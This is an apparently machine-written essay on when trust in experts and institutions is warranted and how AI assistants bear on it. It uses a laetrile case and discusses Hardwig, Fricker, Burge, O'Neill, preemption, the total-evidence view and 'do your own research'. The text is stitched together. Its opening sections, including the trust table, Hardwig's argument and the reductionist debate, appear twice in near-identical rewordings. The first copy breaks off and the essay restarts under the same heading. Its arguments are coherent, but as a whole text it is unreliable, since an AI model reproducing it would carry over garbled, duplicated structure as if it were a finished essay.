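# How AI assistants should support warranted trust in experts and institutions

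## Why do people have to trust experts, and when is that trust warranted?

Trust in experts means believing a claim because people or institutions with specialist knowledge make it. Philosophers treat it as a case of gaining belief or knowledge from testimony, their word for what one person tells another. People now take their doubts to AI assistants, which are conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of those doubts are about expert bodies, meaning institutions such as health agencies, regulators and scientific academies that make claims on specialist authority. An assistant's answer can raise or lower a person's trust in such a body, and either change can be a mistake.

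Take an invented case. A man's sister has cancer, and a friend has urged her to try laetrile, a substance that its promoters sell as a cure. The national health agency states on its website that laetrile does not work. The friend replies that the agency protects the drug companies. The man asks an assistant whether he should believe the agency. He cannot run a clinical trial, and if he read the report of one he would not know whether the researchers had done it well. Four outcomes are possible:

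| | The agency is trustworthy on laetrile | The agency is not trustworthy on laetrile |
|---|---|---|
| **He believes it** | Well-placed trust | Misplaced trust |
| **He does not believe it** | Misplaced distrust | Well-placed distrust |

"Trustworthy" here means competent and honest in the matter at hand, whether or not anyone trusts the agency. The table sorts cases by whether the source is trustworthy, not by whether its claim is true, because a competent and honest agency is sometimes wrong. It also shows why an assistant should neither vouch for every official body nor cast doubt on all of them. Vouching for them all would never cause misplaced distrust, but it would lead people to trust bodies that had become incompetent or dishonest, while casting doubt on them all would lead people to distrust bodies that deserve trust.

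### Hardwig's case for dependence

The man with the sick sister is in an ordinary position. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular kind. He can imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. For some he may lack the ability, since he struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus and doubts that he could follow the case for relativity. Epistemic dependence is having to rely on others for knowledge one cannot check.

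Hardwig then considers two people, A and B. A has done an inquiry and has evidence for a claim. B has no such evidence but has good reasons to think that A has done the inquiry. Hardwig holds that this gives B good reasons to believe the claim, though they are odd reasons because they concern A. The case against laetrile gets no stronger when the man learns that a cancer researcher has studied the trials. And if B relies on A, and A on somebody else, the chain has to end with a person who has the evidence. Hardwig denies that an expert's word is itself evidence for what the expert says, but he points out that most of his argument needs only the weaker premise that B's reasons depend on A's. On either view, evidence about whether a claim is true differs from evidence about the source, meaning evidence about whether the speaker is reliable. A layperson can often get some evidence about the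 source when evidence about the claim is out of reach.

A layperson who relies on an expert may not have done the inquiry, may be unable to learn how, and may be unable to judge the expert's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig thinks the layperson's belief can still be rational. His main argument is that requiring people to hold the evidence themselves would lead to an absurd conclusion. People in any complex culture collectively know far more than one person can, so the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be.

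What about the old advice, which Hardwig takes from Kant, to think for oneself? He calls it a romantic ideal. Someone who followed it across the board would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested", and so less rational than the beliefs of someone who deferred. Nor does checking up on experts restore independence. The patient who asks other physicians about a cardiologist is relying on the other physicians. A layperson may raise objections, but only people with the training can tell whether an objection is any good, so the layperson may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems sound. (Whether one's own reasoning then keeps any weight at all is a further dispute, over the view known as preemption.)

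Scientists also have to trust experts outside their own specialty, and often within it. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that measured how often a beam of light produced particles containing charm quarks. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups then divided up millions of photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. One group spent some 60 person-years on its share, about a third of the data. Many of the 99 would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig concedes that this is an extreme case, but of the 42 papers on particles and fields that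 he counted in one journal over three months that year, only five had a single author. He concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", or the community knows them and no individual does.

Hardwig allows exceptions: a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer because the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or has given in to pressure from others in the field. Such attacks on the person matter more when they come from laypeople, because fellow experts can test the argument itself and will discover the bias. The friend's charge against the health agency is therefore a legitimate type of objection, though it may or may not be true. When experts disagree, Hardwig thinks the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some basis other than reason.

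Hardwig's argument that people must depend on somebody is strong, but it is much weaker on how to choose whom. He defines an expert by sustained inquiry, and claims that experts err less than others wherever such inquiry is both necessary and effective for settling the question. That condition plausibly holds for cancer drugs but fails for astrology, where a lifetime of study makes nobody better at prediction. A layperson may not know whether a given field meets the condition, and Hardwig grants that laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks.

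### What a listener needs before believing

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over how much a hearer must know about a speaker before believing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the two main answers. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that the hearer may believe what people say unless there is some reason not to.

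The first answer goes back to David Hume, who thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more necessary to human life than reasoning from what others report. He held that our confidence in reports comes only from having observed that people tend to tell the truth and that the facts tend to match what they say. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has observed enough. I may need Bill's word to check Alice's, and then somebody else's to check Bill's. Coady also pointed out that nobody has time to confirm a fair sample of history, medicine and biology in person.

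In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) gives up Hume's project of showing, without relying on testimony, that testimony is generally reliable, which she agrees is impossible. She argues that a hearer needs only evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement, and that this evidence must not assume the very point in question. This matters a great deal for institutions, because nearly everything a member of the public knows about a health agency came from other people. If the supporting reasons had to be free of all testimony, hardly anyone could be justified in believing the agency. On Fricker's account, people can use what they have read and heard elsewhere as evidence.

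Fricker defines a trustworthy speaker as one who is both sincere and competent on the point at hand. Competence here means that if the speaker sincerely asserted the point, it would be true. Trustworthiness is therefore a fact about the speaker, and someone who happens to guess right does not have it. On her account, a hearer may presume sincerity while staying alert for signs of deceit, but may presume competence only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On topics where people are often wrong, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities.

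Whether laetrile cures cancer is a topic of that harder sort, so on Fricker's view the man needs some positive reason to think the agency competent. She says a hearer should try to explain why the speaker made the assertion, and she ranks such an explanation above a bare record of past accuracy. The friend has in effect offered one explanation, that the agency is shielding an industry. Another is that researchers tested the substance and found that it didn't work. The man has to decide which explanation better fits what else he knows, for instance whether doctors in countries with different drug companies have reached the same conclusion as the agency.

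Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, took the opposite view. As Prijić-Samaržija (2025) summarises him in *Trust and Testimonial Arrogance in the Digital Era*, people are naturally disposed to speak truthfully and to believe others, and we may rely on what others tell us much as we rely on our senses. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* describes Coady as similarly treating testimony as a source of knowledge in its own right, in many respects on a par with perception and memory. Tyler Burge offers the most elaborate modern version. His Acceptance Principle, which Graham (2016) examines in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, entitles a person to accept any intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge bases this entitlement on a capacity that works normally and would be reliable in normal conditions, so the hearer keeps it after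 a single lie, and even after moving into bad conditions that they have no reason to suspect.

Some cases favour the default view, that we may trust a speaker unless we have reason not to. Small children learn from their parents without any evidence that parents are reliable, and a traveller in a strange city seems justified in following a stranger's directions. Critics respond with the case of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, whom it seems foolish to believe on sight even when there is no evidence against him. Fricker calls the presumptive right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". In reply, *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) draws on the psychology of lie detection to argue that people who monitor speakers for trustworthiness form beliefs no more reliably than people who trust blindly. This is a serious problem for a view that relies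 on the speaker's tone and manner. It is less of a problem when the speaker is an agency, because the useful evidence is then in records and procedures.

For someone in the man's position I doubt that the dispute makes as much practical difference as its length suggests.

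## Why do people have to trust experts, and when is that trust warranted?

Trust in experts means believing a claim because people or institutions with specialist knowledge make it. Philosophers treat it as a case of testimony, in which a person gains a belief or knowledge from what someone tells them. People now take their doubts to AI assistants, conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of these doubts are about expert bodies, institutions such as health agencies, regulators and scientific academies that make claims on specialist authority. The assistant's answer can raise or lower a person's trust in such a body, and either change can be a mistake.

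Take an invented case. A man's sister has cancer, and a friend has urged her to try laetrile, a substance that its promoters sell as a cure. The national health agency states on its website that laetrile does not work. The friend replies that the agency protects the drug companies. The man asks an assistant whether he should believe the agency. He cannot run a clinical trial, and if he read the report of one he would not know whether the researchers had done it well. Four outcomes are possible:

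| | The agency is trustworthy on laetrile | The agency is not trustworthy on laetrile |
|---|---|---|
| He believes it | Well-placed trust | Misplaced trust |
| He does not believe it | Misplaced distrust | Well-placed distrust |

"Trustworthy" here means competent and honest in the matter at hand, whether or not anyone trusts the agency. The table sorts cases by the quality of the source rather than the truth of the claim, since a competent and honest agency is sometimes wrong. It also shows why an assistant should neither vouch for every official body nor cast doubt on all of them. Always vouching would avoid misplaced distrust, but it would lead people into misplaced trust whenever a body was incompetent or dishonest. Always casting doubt would lead people to distrust bodies that are trustworthy.

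### Hardwig's case for dependence

People ordinarily have to rely on others for knowledge they cannot check, which is called epistemic dependence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular kind. He can imagine how he might get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. For some he may lack the ability, since he could not master freshman calculus and doubts that he could ever follow the case for relativity.

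Hardwig then supposes that A has done an inquiry and has evidence for a claim, while B has no such evidence but has good reasons to think that A has done the inquiry. He holds that this gives B good reasons to believe the claim, though they are unusual because they concern A. When the man learns that a cancer researcher has studied the trials, the case against laetrile gets no stronger. If B relies on A, and A on somebody else, the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig denies that an expert's word is itself evidence for what the expert says, but he points out that most of his argument needs only the weaker premise that B's reasons depend on A's. Whether or not he is right to deny this, evidence about whether a claim is true differs from evidence about the source, meaning whether the speaker is reliable. A layperson can often learn something about the source when the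 evidence for the claim is out of reach.

Hardwig thinks a person can rationally believe something on an expert's word even if they have not done the inquiry, cannot learn how to, and cannot judge or even understand the expert's evidence. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more than one person can. If rational belief required holding the evidence oneself, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which is absurd.

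What about the old advice, which Hardwig takes from Kant, to think for oneself? He calls it a romantic ideal. Someone who followed it across the board would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested", and so less rational than the beliefs of someone who deferred. Nor does checking up on experts restore independence. The patient who asks other physicians about a cardiologist is relying on the other physicians. A layperson may raise objections, but only people with the training can tell whether an objection is any good, so the layperson may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems sound. (Whether one's own reasoning then keeps any weight at all is a further dispute, over the view known as preemption.)

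Scientists also have to trust experts outside their own specialty, and often within it. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that reported how often a beam of light produced particles containing charm quarks. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups then divided up millions of photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. One group, which handled about a third of the data, spent some 60 person-years on its share. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might call for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig concedes that this is an extreme case, but of the 42 papers on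 particles and fields that he counted in one journal over three months that year, only five had a single author. He concludes that either people can know things "vicariously" or only the community knows them.

Hardwig accepts that a layperson may sometimes reasonably refuse to defer to an expert on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or has given in to pressure from others in the field. These objections matter more from laypeople than from fellow experts, who can test the argument itself and will discover the bias. So the friend's charge against the health agency is a legitimate kind of objection, though it may not be true. When experts disagree, Hardwig thinks the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some basis other than reason.

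Hardwig's argument is strong on why people need to depend on somebody, but much weaker on whom they should depend on. He defines an expert as someone who has engaged in sustained inquiry, and claims that experts err less than others when such inquiry is both necessary and effective for settling the question. That condition plausibly holds for cancer drugs but fails for astrology, where a lifetime of study makes nobody better at prediction. A layperson may not know which kind of field he is looking at, and Hardwig grants that laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks.

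### What a listener needs before believing

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how much a hearer must know about a speaker for trust to be warranted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the two main answers. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is some reason not to.

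Reductionism goes back to David Hume, who thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more necessary to human life than reasoning from what others report. He held that confidence in reports comes only from having observed that people tend to tell the truth and that the facts tend to match what they say. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady pressed the objection that nobody has observed enough. A hearer may need Bill's word to check Alice's, and then somebody else's to check Bill's. Coady added that nobody has time to confirm a fair sample of history, medicine and biology in person.

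In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker gives up Hume's general project of showing, without relying on testimony, that testimony is reliable on the whole. She agrees that nobody could show this, but argues that a hearer needs only evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement, as long as that evidence doesn't assume the point in question. This matters a great deal for institutions, because nearly everything a member of the public knows about a health agency came from other people. If the supporting reasons had to be free of all testimony, hardly anyone could be justified in believing the agency. Fricker's view lets people use what they have read and heard elsewhere as evidence.

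Fricker defines a trustworthy speaker as one who is sincere and competent on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. Trustworthiness is meant to be a fact about the speaker, so a person who happens to guess right does not have it. Fricker holds that a hearer may presume sincerity, provided the hearer stays alert for signs of deceit. The hearer may presume competence only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On topics where people are often wrong, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities.

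Whether laetrile cures cancer is one of those harder topics, so on Fricker's view the man needs some positive reason to think the agency competent. She says a hearer should try to explain why the speaker made the assertion, and she ranks such an explanation above a mere record of past accuracy. The friend has suggested one explanation, that the agency is shielding an industry. Another is that researchers tested the substance and it did nothing. The man has to decide which explanation better fits what else he knows, such as whether health agencies in other countries have reached the same conclusion.

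Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, took the opposite view. *Trust and Testimonial Arrogance in the Digital Era* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2025) summarises his position: people are naturally disposed to speak truthfully and to believe others, and they may rely on what others tell them much as they rely on their senses. Coady holds a similar view. According to a review in Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, he treats testimony as a source of knowledge in its own right, in many respects on a par with perception and memory. Tyler Burge developed an elaborate modern version. His Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept any intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) examines the principle's foundations at length. For Burge, the entitlement rests on a capacity that is working normally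 and would be reliable in normal conditions. A single lie therefore doesn't remove it, and neither does a move into bad conditions that the hearer has no reason to suspect.

Each side has counterexamples to the other's view. Small children learn from their parents without any evidence that parents are reliable, and a traveller in a strange city seems justified in following a stranger's directions. Critics of the default view point to the anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, whom it seems foolish to believe on sight even with no evidence against him. Fricker calls the presumptive right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, answers her from the psychology of lie detection, arguing that people who monitor speakers for trustworthiness form beliefs no more reliably than people who trust blindly. This is a serious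 problem for a view that relies on the speaker's tone and manner. It is less of a problem when the speaker is an agency, because the useful evidence is then in records and procedures rather than demeanour.

The dispute between Burge and Fricker makes little practical difference for the man with the sick sister. Burge would have let him believe the agency when he first read its page, but the friend has since given him a reason for doubt. To find out whether it is a good reason, he needs evidence about the agency, which Fricker would have required from the start. The two views still disagree about a person who has heard nothing against the agency. Burge would let that person believe it at once, while Fricker would first want some ground for thinking the agency competent.

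Prijić-Samaržija goes further and argues that the internet gives even Reid's followers reason to demand evidence most of the time. They already demand it in circumstances of unusual risk, she notes, and anonymous sources and deliberate disinformation have made those circumstances the norm. This argument is persuasive for an unsigned post, but less so for a statement that an agency publishes under its own name. Raising the standard of proof for every source will also lead people to reject sound ones.

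### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People can believe what an agency publishes without trusting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* credits Annette Baier with the standard way of distinguishing trust from mere reliance. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it breaks, but they can feel betrayed when a person they trusted fails them. Baier thought that trust also requires an expectation of goodwill, but critics reply that people trust strangers without presuming any. Katherine Hawley instead distinguishes trust from reliance by commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* discusses her example of someone who counts on a companion to bring lunch. This is only reliance if the companion has made no commitment, but if the two regularly eat together and have discussed tomorrow's meal, the companion owes an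 apology for not bringing lunch.

Commitment explains trust in institutions better than goodwill does. A health agency has no feelings towards the man, but it has taken on the job of telling the public the truth about medicines. Its staff betrayed him if they buried trials that favoured laetrile, and let him down in a lesser way if they made an honest error. He may be able to rely on the assistant he is talking to, but not to trust it in this sense. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists can only rely on the AI applications they use, and cannot trust them in the full sense, because such systems cannot take responsibility for what they do. Some philosophers defend a less demanding notion of trust that does extend to machines.

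Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or institution being trusted, and either can exist without the other. Both depend on the subject matter. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) says she might trust a family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. Pollsters who ask whether people trust "doctors" miss such distinctions. People's answers to pollsters can also differ from what they do. O'Neill adds that people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations, and get cross when the hospital delays them.

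O'Neill argues more broadly that the goal should be to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who do not, rather than to raise trust overall. "Nobody sensible simply wants more trust," she writes in *How to trust intelligently* (2013). In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gives the example of investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings. Misplaced trust benefits people who deceive others, she notes in the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*.

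For an assistant's purposes, warranted trust is trust in a source that is reliable on the matter, held in a way that would change if the source became unreliable. Suppose a neighbour believes whatever the health agency publishes and would go on believing it even if drug companies took over the agency. The agency is honest and competent today, but the neighbour's trust is well placed only by luck, so it isn't warranted. Nor is the trust of someone deceived by a skilled fraud, however careful he was, because the source was unreliable. The Stanford entry would call his trust "justified", because it rests on good evidence, but not "well-grounded", and on Burge's account he may have been entitled to his belief throughout. Those judgments concern whether he is to blame, but an assistant also has to care whether he loses his savings.

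The second half is met if news of a serious failure at the agency would probably reach the man and, if it did, would lower his trust. It cannot require him to audit the agency, because Hardwig's argument would then rule out nearly all warranted trust. It also does not favour people who would abandon the agency over any accusation, since accusations arrive whether or not the agency has become less reliable.

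### What institutions add

People can test whether a friend or a family doctor deserves their trust by asking questions and watching how the answers hold up over time, but nobody can do this with a scientific academy. The chapter *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020) argues more generally that trust on this larger scale needs new or modified mechanisms that both make institutions more trustworthy and reliably signal this to the public.

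Science has several practices that reduce how much colleagues must trust one another. Koskinen describes how researchers train newcomers, criticise each other's results, review papers before publication and document their work so that other experts can check it if necessary. These practices never remove the need for trust, since somebody has to trust the reviewers and the record-keepers. Replication, in which a second team repeats the first team's work, serves mostly as a deterrent. Hardwig observes that scientists do not repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it seems fishy. Competition has some of the same deterrent effect. Bugg, for example, expected another group to measure the lifespan of charmed particles considerably better within three years.

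Professional rules and sanctions give outsiders a further reason to trust. Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that a person is entitled by default to trust someone to do something when a norm that is actually in force requires it, unless there are signs to the contrary. This is a useful middle position between Fricker and Burge. The man need not know anything about the particular scientist who reviewed the laetrile trials, provided that scientist works under enforced rules against faking data. Enforcement matters because a code of conduct that nobody enforces supports very little trust.

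Two accounts apply such ideas directly to public trust in science. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian Naomi Oreskes bases trust on the social process by which communities of experts criticise and vet claims. She thinks this process works better when the community is diverse, because people with different backgrounds notice different unstated assumptions. In a 2019 paper on epistemic public trust in science, the philosophers Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus argue that for a person's trust to be warranted, the claim must come from reliable research, the scientists must report it honestly, and the person must rely on them because of good reasons to think both. A stronger form of trust also requires scientists to weigh the risks of error as that person would. Researchers have to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator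 mainly concerned to avoid approving a harmful drug will demand more proof than one mainly concerned to avoid withholding a useful drug. A person can therefore accept that an agency is honest and skilled and still reasonably object to how much evidence it required.

The existence of checks is only partial evidence that they work. In her Reith Lectures, the source of her remarks on doctors and pollsters, O'Neill mostly criticises forms of accountability that do damage. Managers pick performance indicators because they are easy to measure, and professionals then work to meet them. A hospital can shorten its waiting list by favouring the procedures that shorten it fastest, regardless of medical priorities. She thinks publishing everything does not solve this, because large amounts of material that readers cannot assess add to their uncertainty. It helps if readers can trace a particular claim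 to a particular source and check it in some way, and if independent people with enough time and experience judge the institution's work and report what they find. For the man asking about laetrile, a named trial and an outside review of it would be more useful than the agency's complete archive.

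## Should a person's own reasoning still count against an expert's word?

Suppose the man with the sick sister has decided that the health agency is competent and honest about laetrile, but he still remembers his friend's stories of two people who took it and recovered. Should the stories make him a little less confident in the agency's verdict, or should he set them aside? Hardwig thought a layperson may have to accept that an objection fails even while it seems sound, but this doesn't settle whether the objection should still count for anything. Philosophers who defend preemption hold that an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons on the matter. Their opponents defend the total-evidence view, on which a person should treat an expert's word as strong evidence and weigh it with their other evidence.

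### The track-record argument

The idea of preemption comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who applied it to political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, recounts Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would cost her money, but neither fact affects her decision. Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that an authority's belief should likewise be a reason that replaces a person's other reasons. She thinks people should treat someone as an authority when they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing that person than by working it out themselves.

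Raz's main argument is about track records. Suppose someone knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does. He makes up his own mind first, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight where they differ. His error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where this changes his answer, but stays the same in those where he still overrules the authority. He would therefore do better to let the authority's judgement replace his own every time. Zagzebski adds experiments on guessing which light will flash next. If the green light comes up 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about three-quarters of the trials and are right only 62.5% of the time.

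Arnon Keren accepts preemption but rejects this defence of it. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), he objects that Zagzebski neglects the differences between authority over action and authority over belief. An investor has to sell a share or keep it, but a believer can also suspend judgement, which avoids a false belief. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, so a person still does best by copying the authority. She concedes that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones could reasonably suspend judgement more often.

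### A worked example

Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a layperson 60%, their errors are independent, and both answers to each question start out equally likely. The expert's answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the layperson's by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. When the two agree, the odds that they are right are 9 × 1.5, or 13.5 to 1. When they disagree, the odds that the expert is right are 9 ÷ 1.5, or 6 to 1. A layperson who preempts ignores their own judgement and so puts the odds at 9 to 1 in both cases.

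| | Share of questions | Confidence in the expert's answer under preemption | Confidence on the total-evidence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 58% | 90% | about 93% |
| They disagree | 42% | 90% | about 86% |

On both views, a person should accept the expert's answer every time and will get 90 questions in 100 right. The loss that Raz describes comes from overruling the expert. In 100 questions, the expert and the layperson will disagree on about 42, and the expert will be right on 36 of these. A layperson who sided with himself in half of the disagreements would get only 75 questions right, but nobody who weighed the evidence correctly would do that. Lackey makes the same reply to Raz, that a person can always follow the authority because the authority's word always outweighs their own reasons, even though those reasons still count. The track-record argument is then left with the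 concern that people weigh evidence badly, which the experiment with the lights supports. That concern makes deference a sensible habit, but it does not show that a person's own reasons count for nothing.

The two views lead to different decisions when the confidence required lies between their figures. Suppose a drug is worth taking only if one is at least 88% sure that it is safe. The expert says it is safe, but the layperson judges that it is not. Under preemption she should take it, and on the total-evidence view she should wait. The views also differ on when to suspend judgement. If a false belief is seven times as bad as a true belief is good, then on the total-evidence view she should suspend judgement whenever she disagrees with the expert, while under preemption she should go on believing him.

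The layperson also does better not to defer on every question if she can tell when she is unusually reliable. Her 60% is an average, and on a few questions she might be right 95% of the time and know which ones they are. When she and the expert disagree on one of those, the odds are 19 to 9 that she is right. Lackey therefore argues that following an authority except when one knows or is certain that it is wrong would work better than always following it. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers that laypeople can seldom know this and that their certainty is a poor guide, since it often comes from ignorance of the subject.

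Studies of the Monty Hall puzzle are good evidence for Hexsel's point about certainty. In the puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to show that there is no car behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, cites studies in which about 85% of people refused to switch, although switching raises the chance of winning from one-third to two-thirds. People who find the mathematicians' answer, that the contestant should switch, absurd are usually wrong.

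The example depends on the layperson's judgement being independent of the expert's. The man's stories are not independent. Cancer researchers know that patients sometimes recover after taking a useless substance, and they run trials partly to find out whether the substance made the difference. If the agency has already taken such stories into account, he would be counting them twice by adding them to its verdict. Katherine Dormandy argues that a person's own reason adds support when an expert agrees, and the rise from 90% to 93% shows that she is right about independent reasons. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, doubts that double counting is a problem even for shared reasons. He points out that "the expert believes this partly because of my reason" is a different thought from the reason itself. But two different thoughts can still carry the same information.

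### Which reasons survive

Grundmann and Jan Constantin defend a narrower kind of preemption. In Grundmann's example, a pupil named Sara hears that Einstein denied that any two events are either simultaneous or not. This conflicts with all her experience. But Einstein knew about everyday experience too, and he was much better than she is at working out what it implies. If she adds her own experience to his verdict, she will move at least slightly away from what she herself takes to be the best assessment of the evidence. She can therefore no longer use her experience to judge this question. Grundmann compares it to the red appearance of objects that someone has learned are lit by a red lamp.

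The argument works only if Sara has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence Einstein lacked, that he was relying on considerations from outside physics, or that the same evidence permits several rational answers. Even then, she loses only her reasons from within physics. She can still reject an expert's claim because most other experts reject it, because it contradicts itself, or because it conflicts with what another discipline has established.

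This suits the man's case well. His friend's stories don't count, because they are medical evidence of a kind the agency has surely considered. The charge that the agency protects drug companies still counts, because it concerns the agency's honesty. So would a fact about his sister's health that the agency could not have known when it wrote general advice. But it can be hard to tell what an expert has considered. Jäger retells a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly one leg of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and climbed into his own plane without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he had no way of knowing whether the instructor had considered his calculations.

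The narrower view has trouble with outrageous advice. Zagzebski imagines a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient may trust her own belief that this is absurd more than she trusts the physician. Lackey and Grundmann both object that the patient would then be using the reasons that preemption is supposed to have removed. Grundmann's solution is that the patient would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors wrote them. This doesn't help a patient in an isolated community who knows of no other doctors. Grundmann accepts that it could be rational for her to believe the physician, but most people will find it easier to give up the theory than to accept this.

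### The predatory expert

Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) raises a more serious problem, directed at both the original version of preemption and the newer, modified ones. A predatory expert uses their standing as a cover for abuse within their field. Jäger's *False Authorities* (2024) discusses her main example, Larry Nassar, a team doctor for the US women's gymnastics team who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women while claiming to treat them. Suppose a patient suspects that something is wrong and the doctor assures her that the procedure is standard. Whether it is standard is a medical question, so if his word replaces her own reasons on medical questions, she has to believe him. A patient who deferred completely could never catch him.

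Jäger replies that Nassar was an expert but not a genuine authority, because a genuine authority reliably uses its competence to help people find out what they want to know. That may be a good definition, but it doesn't help the patient, because she can't tell which kind of doctor she has.

Hexsel's reply is more promising: a patient has reason to adopt an expert's belief only if she has reason to think the expert holds it. Nassar was lying, and if the abuse began before he reassured a patient, she already had grounds to doubt his sincerity. This reply helps in some cases, but it makes too much depend on timing, because a doctor should not be able to remove a patient's grounds for suspicion by speaking first.

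Evidence about a claim is often also evidence about its source. The patient's sense that no proper examination would go like this is a reason to doubt that the procedure is standard, and therefore also a reason to doubt the doctor. Grundmann's argument for preemption relies on the expert being better at assessing evidence, but that skill has no bearing on whether the expert reports the assessment honestly. The total-evidence view handles this better because it allows a person to give almost no weight to their own medical opinions when deciding what is medically true, and still trust someone less for making a sufficiently strange claim.

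### "Do your own research"

People who distrust official advice often tell others to do their own research. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer compares three ways to approach a controversial issue: accept what the experts conclude, assess the evidence oneself, or give up on finding the answer. He argues that assessing the evidence oneself is usually worse than either alternative for gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones. In the worked example, a layperson who always acted on her own conclusions would get 60 of 100 questions right, when she could have got 90 right by following the available expert.

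Neil Levy goes further in *Do Your Own Research!* (2022), arguing that lay research into expert topics tends to destroy knowledge people already had. It can replace a true belief with a false one, or weaken people's grounds for a belief that is true. One of Grundmann's examples shows how this can happen even when the facts people find are roughly right. The towers of the World Trade Center took 14 to 16 seconds to collapse, and an object dropped from the top would have taken about 9. Laypeople can easily look up both times without knowing how far apart they should be, and to many of them the gap looks too small without explosives on many floors. Experts ran simulations and found that the collapse should have taken about as long as it did.

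Amateurs also come across real experts who are speaking outside their field, which Nathan Ballantyne calls "epistemic trespassing" in his 2019 paper "Epistemic Trespassing." One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment. When medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not work, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. On either view of deference, Pauling's word counts as an expert's only on subjects he had expert competence in, though someone looking into cancer cures might reasonably be impressed by his Nobel Prize.

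These arguments count against research that aims to overrule the experts, but not against trying to understand what the experts say. Levy himself recommends "exploratory inquiry," in which people read and ask questions without expecting to confirm or refute the expert view. Similarly, Grundmann describes a layperson who first believes the expert and then tries to work out how the evidence leads to the expert's conclusion. Jäger points out that good teachers do not want pupils to discard their own reasons, because pupils learn by finding out where those reasons go wrong.

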